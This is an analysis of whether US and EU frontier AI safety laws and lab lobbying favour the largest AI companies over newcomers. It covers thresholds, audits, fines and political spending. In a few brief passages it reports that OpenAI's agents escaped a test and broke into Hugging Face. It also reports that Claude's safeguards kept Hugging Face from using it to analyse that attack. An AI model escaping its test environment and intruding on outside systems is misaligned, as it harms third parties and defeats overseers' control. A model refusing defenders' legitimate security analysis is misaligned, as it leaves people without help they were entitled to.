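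Warnings from people with nothing to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton's after he left Google, are weak evidence of a company's motives for repeating them. In Yandle's theory, bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales depended on Baptists who sincerely supported the bans on moral grounds. A company could likewise benefit from safety warnings that other people sincerely believe.

The best evidence that a company believes its own safety warnings is a large cost that it bears alone. In the example, a lab that tests while its rival does not gives up $3 billion a year. A company interested only in profit would do that only if it expected to get the money back, perhaps through a better reputation with customers. Refusing to give up the money is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a lab that fears the technology may also fear leaving it to a less careful rival.

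## Laws and proposals: whom the rules would bind

Bills and statutes show whether the heaviest duties fall on newcomers or on the largest labs. It also matters whether developers need permission or only have to publish information, and whether developers of open-weight models could comply at all.

Most of the rules apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, 10²⁶ costs about $140 million and 10²⁷ costs about $1.4 billion. These figures exclude failed experiments and salaries, but they roughly indicate which companies a threshold could cover.

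### From a licence to a duty to publish

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The agency could take the licence away from a developer that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Altman wanted to spare small companies but gave no number for the threshold, so how many were spared would have depended on where the agency set the threshold. Congress never enacted the proposal.

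California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required no licence, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. They also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

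The $100 million test protected nearly all startups, but developers of open-weight models would have remained responsible for modified versions of their models unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the changes. After publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), developers could not have monitored those versions.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A rule that spares startups will also miss any danger that comes from them, a problem that has affected every later proposal.

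California's next law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks before releasing a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about their models and reporting serious incidents. SB 53 requires no outside audit and gives the state no power to block a release. It also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would help newcomers if the state paid to build it.

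New York's RAISE Act ended up very similar to California's law. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the fines and adopted California's thresholds. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee the largest developers. Illinois has since added a requirement for independent audits, the main distinguishing feature of its bill according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

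### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of all systemic-risk models, open-source or not, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its model does not pose such a risk.

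The Act has no revenue test for these duties, so a startup that trains a model above the threshold has the same basic obligations as Google. The accompanying code of practice does allow smaller companies simpler ways to comply. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025.

| Rule | Whom the main duties bind | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
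|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal | Developers above an unspecified level of capability | Licence, safety standards, audits | Loss of the licence | Never enacted |
| SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training cost | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly audit | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500m in revenue | Published framework, risk assessments, incident reports | $1m per violation | In force |
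| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1m, then $3m | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the company's revenue | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Fixed fines burden small companies much more than large ones. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which would hardly affect Anthropic because it takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue could cost it about $2 billion.

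### What compliance might cost

There are few good estimates of what these laws cost developers. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. That estimate covers products such as recruitment software. It doesn't include the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

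A disclosure law should be cheap for a company large enough to be covered. If complying with SB 53 takes ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, it costs $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The frontier labs were already writing much of what the law requires. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic produced one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If he is right, the law is a weak barrier to entry, but it may also do little for safety.

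One contract suggests that a thorough audit could cost much more than the $20 million a year in the earlier example. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That works out to $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annual revenue but would be 40% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. The contract is voluntary and involves a very large lab, and a smaller developer with fewer models would need less work.

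### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they released in June. The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size, and PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* lists the thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including major updates. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

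Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, very large developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. OpenAI passed both higher thresholds in 2025 alone, and Anthropic is almost certainly in the same group, based on its figures for 2025 and 2026. The strictest duties would therefore apply to the companies that critics accuse of wanting them.

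The lower tier could burden a challenger with little revenue, like the smallest company in the earlier example. But such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion over three years, so a $20 million audit would add at most about 6% to its average annual spending. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would fall outside both tiers, however dangerous its model was.

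Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and could restrict a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier.

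Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A single set of rules helps small companies, which cannot easily pay lawyers to follow a different law in every state. It would also help the largest labs if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws. In September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

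### Other plans for testing and licensing

Some members of Congress want the government itself to test AI models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to have the Department of Energy test models above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, which would stop the leading labs first.

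Another plan would create a testing body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. David Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expected a backlog of models awaiting tests, which he said would slow the United States down badly.

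Lawmakers can reduce that risk with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects newcomers from an endless wait, but an understaffed centre would then provide little safety. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

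### Anthropic's proposals from June to November

Anthropic published three versions of its preferred rules in 2026, one of them by accident. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a detailed framework that would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish risk reports every six months, hire an independent evaluator and protect their models from theft. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The framework offered lawmakers several ways to stop an unsafe release, from court orders to a ban on new releases until the developer had fixed its violations.

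In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications and take payment from the labs they inspected. Federal law would override some state rules. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

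On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. He still opposes a pause, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed summary of the five:

1. Risk assessments. A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
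2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside inspectors would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
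5. Pacing. An agency would set limits on capabilities and block models that passed them without adequate safeguards, even if they posed no imminent danger.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. His outline offers no protection from lawsuits, which counts against the idea that labs want approval in exchange for such protection.

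The table compares how easily each plan would let the government stop a model.

| Plan | Who would check the model | When the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluators | Several options, based on missing or poor evaluations or a finding of significant risk |
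| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | When a court agrees that the risk is imminent and very large |
| Amodei's November outline | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | When the risk is unacceptable, or capabilities pass a limit without matching safeguards |

### Why approval in advance is a stronger barrier

Under a disclosure law, a new company can release its model on the day it publishes the required report. If the report is poor, the company may pay a fine later, when it already has customers. Under an approval system, the company earns nothing from the model until the agency decides.

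Suppose a challenger has spent $2 billion on a model and its investors require 15% a year. A 90-day review costs it about $75 million in financing. If the model would have sold well for only a year before better ones arrived, the challenger also loses a quarter of that time. An established lab may face the same delay with its newest model, but it can keep selling its older ones.

Power over training is even stronger. A newcomer that cannot train its model has nothing to sell and no way to show that the model is safe. Investors would have to risk their money before knowing whether the agency would allow the project, and some would refuse.

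However, the leading labs would be the first to reach any limit on capabilities. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore erase much of the leader's advantage, especially if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier. A lab in second place would gain most, because it could catch up while the leader waited.

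The effect on later entrants depends on whether the agency raises the limit over time, which Amodei leaves it to decide. If the limit stays fixed, each newcomer, with fewer staff and less money than the leaders, will have to pass a test the leaders have already passed. That would be the control over entry that Stigler described. If the agency raises the limit as safeguards improve, companies a year or two behind the leaders may never need approval.

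### Cheaper computing and old thresholds

Sacks objects mainly to the threshold in Anthropic's plans. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that today's leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵. A critic quoted by Hot Air says California and New York both chose 10²⁶. In October Sacks had predicted that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

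Anthropic's June framework combines a compute threshold with a financial one, so a startup that spends $14 million on training is exempt unless it also has $500 million in AI revenue or spends $1 billion on research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the October draft represented the framework's proposals. If the draft kept both thresholds, Sacks's warning about small developers is wrong for now.

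His prediction is more plausible for medium-sized companies. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations will cost about $2.3 million in five years. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue might then train such a model routinely and take on the duties of a frontier lab. The framework adjusts its dollar figures for inflation and calls for an agency to review the criteria every year, but it does not guarantee that the compute threshold will rise. The FRONTIER Act would protect such companies better, because the Commerce Department could raise its thresholds by regulation and would have to review them at least every two years.

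Safety is a reason not to raise the threshold. If researchers find ways to train a dangerous model with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss it and a higher one will miss more. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that the computing power needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold would match the danger more closely, but it could also bring small companies under rules written for the largest.

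### Weights that nobody can recall

In June Amodei called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete other people's copies. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to block an open-weight model before its release, and has good reason to be stricter with it.

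This difference is a real safety concern, and it also favours closed labs. Developers of open-weight models would struggle to meet the monitoring duties that Ball warned about, and the same problem could arise under the AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026. That bill would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Unless the duty applied only to copies the developer controls, as it did in SB 1047, it would effectively ban releasing the weights of covered models.

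Banning such releases could also reduce safety. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards restrict cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, an open model. Hugging Face might have got access to a closed model another way, but the case shows that a rule against open weights could hurt defenders as well as rival AI companies.

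American rules would have little direct effect on the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would bind only American labs and also that it would push non-Western models out of the market, but the same rule could not easily do both. Unless the law also covered hosting, American cloud companies could keep offering Chinese models, so strict rules might even help Moonshot at the expense of American open-weight developers.

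Amodei's requests about China are a more direct threat to those rivals. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, he wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese access to data centres abroad and act against distillation. Distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers, can make a cheap competitor much stronger. These measures have a security purpose, but they would also slow the companies that put the most pressure on Anthropic's prices. They don't depend on a compute threshold, and their effect on Anthropic's competitors is easier to predict than that of any audit.

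### Who audits the auditors

A shortage of auditors could keep out newcomers even if the law treated everyone fairly. Amuse on X compares the shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. A large lab could book inspections years ahead, while a startup might run out of money during the wait. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a government watchdog to study the market for verifiers every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. The Act's verifiers would serve only very large developers, so a startup would not need one.

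Critics also say Anthropic would choose its own inspectors. The American Conservative points to funding and family ties between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hot Air claims that nobody outside Anthropic's circle could do the work. Accenture's contract contradicts that claim, since a global consulting firm has now entered the market. But a firm that receives $1 billion from a lab also has an obvious conflict of interest.

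Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticised the October draft as too loose, saying that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. That would keep costs low for newcomers but make the audits almost worthless. Anthropic's June framework had suggested better protections, including an industry fund to pay evaluators and the random assignment of highly rated evaluators to labs. Both would also help small developers, who have less bargaining power with auditors.

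### Which rules fit the charge

The accusation that safety rules protect the largest AI companies from startups fits SB 53 and the final RAISE Act least. Their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, they don't require developers to get permission, and open-weight developers can comply by publishing documents and reporting incidents. The accusation fits the FRONTIER Act only slightly better, because its strictest requirements apply only to companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic.

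Europe's rules fit the claim that safety regulation protects the largest companies somewhat better, because they have a lower training-compute threshold and no revenue test, and their systemic-risk duties also cover open-weight models. SB 1047 would have spared small companies but made it legally risky to publish the weights of a very large model.

Of the proposed safety rules, Altman's licensing plan best fits the claim that safety warnings protect the largest companies. It would have given an agency control over who could enter the market, and it set no limit to protect newcomers. Amodei's November outline fits next best because it includes the power to block training. He argues that the regulation he supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", and the earlier framework supports this. But a rule that exempts small companies can still protect large ones from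 competition with each other. The American Conservative notes that during the Depression the head of General Electric proposed industry cartels limited to companies with at least 50 employees. A compulsory slowdown could likewise exempt every startup and still relieve the leading labs of an expensive race.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court, so it would rarely keep a newcomer out of the market. The draft is instead open to the accusation that the government would rarely be able to stop Anthropic either.

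## Lobbying records and interviews: what companies ask for

A bill's text shows who would have to comply with it, but not who asked for each clause. A company that believes its own warnings should ask lawmakers for the same things in private as in public. Most lobbying leaves no public transcript, so researchers have to reconstruct it from interviews, news reports, letters, filings and occasional leaks.

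### What policy experts saw

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and campaign groups. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
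|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Rely on deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
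| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Most of these experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of the three experts doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had nothing to protect. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has had $17 billion in revenue in a single quarter. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars, which is still a good argument about companies trying to compete at the frontier. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them.

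The paper also reports that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore praise regulation under its own name while its trade association lobbies against it.

Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and people at campaign groups may be quicker than others to see undue influence. Even so, most of those interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The paper also cites figures showing that industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and that 77% of the AI meetings senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry. These figures measure access but don't show what industry asked for.

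### Counting capture in news stories

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can interfere with regulation, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws. Two people separately labelled the instances in 100 news articles, then settled their differences. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

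They also recorded the arguments that companies and politicians used. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Coding of this kind shows which tactics and arguments journalists report, but not how often companies use unreported tactics or whether a tactic worked. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers took 25 from a collection on regulation and capture that they and their colleagues had compiled, and 75 from Reuters coverage of AI summits and the negotiations over Europe's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

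The labels also involve a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One reader labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, but the other did not, and they dropped the label. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their call for policymakers to treat it as an emergency is based on more than the count.

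The list of arguments is more useful for judging the accusation against the labs. The researchers found 11 recurring arguments, nearly all for fewer, later or voluntary rules. None was that AI is so dangerous that only trusted companies should build it. But the researchers were looking for resistance to regulation, and might have missed a company that used regulation against its competitors. The Reuters articles also came from periods that exclude Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023 and the last months of the fight over California's SB 1047.

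### Evidence in public comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, which gives companies a chance to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry understands. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

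Tran and colleagues found that, among public comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. When businesses did cite something, it was usually a website. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

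Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The researchers suggest this is because companies leave the detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them. This fits the interviewees' account that associations do much of the opposing.

The study did not record which rules each company wanted, so its results don't show whether a company wanted strict rules for its rivals or no rules at all. A company that can get a private meeting may also have little reason to put its best evidence in a public comment.

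### Safety research as a reason to wait

Andrew Ng and David Sacks accuse the labs of using fear to get regulation, while Yew and Judge describe companies using safety work to avoid it. In 2023 OpenAI told the American government that methods for measuring AI risks were still "nascent" and that officials should help develop them. Amodei made a similar point about SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the youth of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

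Yew and Judge see a loop in this. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but too immature to support a law. More research then becomes the answer to both problems, and the companies pay for much of it.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A company can reasonably act on a test that is right 80% of the time, but a court would hesitate to impose a large fine based on it. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques fail, and their evidence concerns the argument's effect more than the motives behind it. However, if the science is not developed enough to support detailed rules, companies also cannot be sure that their voluntary promises are enough.

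### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's record has the widest gap between public and private requests. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The following month, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In a paper it sent them in 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as its GPT-3 model was not high-risk by itself. If lawmakers agreed, the Act's strictest duties would apply to such a model only if someone put it to a risky use.

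Altman could defend both positions, because he wanted licences for future models much more capable than GPT-3. But the European duties were close to becoming law and would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the American licence was only an idea.

According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, large parts of the technology industry also fought hard against California's SB 1047, even though it covered only the most expensive models. OpenAI was among the opponents. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had proposed that the White House offer AI companies easier access to government contracts to encourage them to sign up for federal oversight. OpenAI also wanted a copyright exemption for AI training and cited competition with China in support.

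That August, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. The letter urged him not to pass any AI regulation that could drive start-ups out of the state, according to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*. A company might well cite start-ups to avoid its own duties, but it would be unlikely to make this argument if it wanted to burden start-ups.

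Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for safety laws, says OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both California bills. He also says the company got New York's RAISE Act weakened by pressing Governor Hochul to bring it close to California's law. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he is not a neutral source, but the changes to the RAISE Act did go in the direction he describes.

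OpenAI changed course in 2026. In June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the state laws had in common. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism".

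The requests became stronger after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted a tougher version of the law it had opposed a year earlier. Its main request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, was that developers should have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, a duty that would have covered OpenAI's own accident.

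On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026). NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some that it had lobbied against. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) calls the statement a major push for binding rules and links it to several incidents in which AI agents had accessed outside systems.

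OpenAI's proposal would do little to remove the cheap rivals that threaten the company's prices. OpenAI asks that the rules cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and that nobody use them to restrict open models. The proposal could still slow a challenger building frontier models, because it would require evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI also wants the requirements to depend on a model's capabilities, not the company's size, so a small developer with a very capable model would have to meet them too.

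The break-in explains the timing of the strongest requests, but not the whole change, because the June blueprint came before it. Another possible reason is that states had already begun to pass laws. A company that expects three or more sets of state rules may prefer one national set, even if it would rather have had no rules. OpenAI supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once there is a comprehensive federal framework.

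### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic has supported more of these bills than OpenAI has, though it has often asked for changes. In 2024 it wanted SB 1047 to give the state less power to act before harm occurred, and it got part of what it asked for. Amodei then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a plan in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate later rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, while legislators were still debating it.

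| Measure | Support | Opposition or requests to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 | Anthropic; OpenAI from 2026 | OpenAI in 2025 |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, once Hochul had agreed a milder version | OpenAI, according to Calvin |
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, if a comprehensive federal framework replaces them; Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban |

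Companies that promote open models asked mainly for exemptions. Yew and Judge report that Google wanted the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act because such software was "critically important to AI innovation". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Those exceptions would have helped small developers and also Meta, one of the largest companies in the world.

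The best evidence of what Anthropic asks for in private is the draft bill that Politico published in October 2026. It was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June, giving the government less power to stop a model and setting looser rules for evaluators.

This counts against Anthropic's candour, but it does not fit a plan to burden rivals. The lighter duties would have applied to every company the bill covered, and a lab that wanted to hold back its competitors would not let them hire lenient inspectors. Anthropic may have wanted lighter duties for itself, or it may have written a bill it thought Congress would pass. In November, after the leak drew criticism, Amodei proposed much stronger government powers, so publicity may have affected what the company was willing to ask for.

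### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but that covered all its federal lobbying, not only AI. The filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not which side the company took, so the spending totals can't show whether a company wanted more regulation or less.

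Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups usually announce what they want. The largest AI group in the 2026 midterm campaign was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing and would support AI-friendly politicians of both parties. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

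Official filings show that the super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The two founders of Andreessen Horowitz have each given another $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. If both reports cover the same period, these four people provided almost all of the money.

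The filings leave out part of the network. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes an offshoot called Build American AI, a non-profit that runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors.

In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. Leading the Future spent millions of dollars opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. It later endorsed the act. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois safety bill only after it had passed, shortly after OpenAI endorsed it.

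OpenAI has tried to distance itself from the super PAC, but The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses the company of lying about its role in creating it. OpenAI and the super PAC made their endorsements at similar times, which may point to a link, but both could have been reacting to the same political change. Brockman's donations are personal, and not all of OpenAI's staff agree with him. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules, while the Brockmans gave over 100 times as much to the super PAC.

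Anthropic has spent money to support AI rules. Shitlist's *The AI Safety Racket Goes Full Tammany Hall*, a hostile anonymous article, says the company gave $20 million to the group Public First Action. It adds that the group was spending $450,000 to support Bores when Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on attack advertisements. If the $20 million figure is right, Anthropic's donation was about a quarter of what Leading the Future had received by June.

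A donation of that size shows that Anthropic really wants some regulation and isn't just pretending to. It doesn't show why, because a company might consider $20 million well spent whether it feared AI or wanted protection from competitors.

### Who gains from fewer rules

Many of the people who accuse the labs of regulatory capture would themselves make money from weaker regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in start-ups. A hypothetical rule that cost each start-up $2 million a year would cost a portfolio of 50 companies $100 million a year. Compared with that, the $50 million that the firm's founders gave to Leading the Future could be a sensible business expense. The founders may also believe what they say about innovation, and Amodei may believe what he says about danger.

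Nvidia and the developers of open-weight models would also gain from fewer rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* questions whether companies are sincere when they allege regulatory capture in their own interest, and cites Andreessen as one example.

Small companies can also influence rules in their favour, as small oil refineries did in Stigler's example. Two of the experts interviewed for that paper independently brought up Mistral. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital policy, became an adviser to the company and a shareholder. He then lobbied for a provision in the European AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements.

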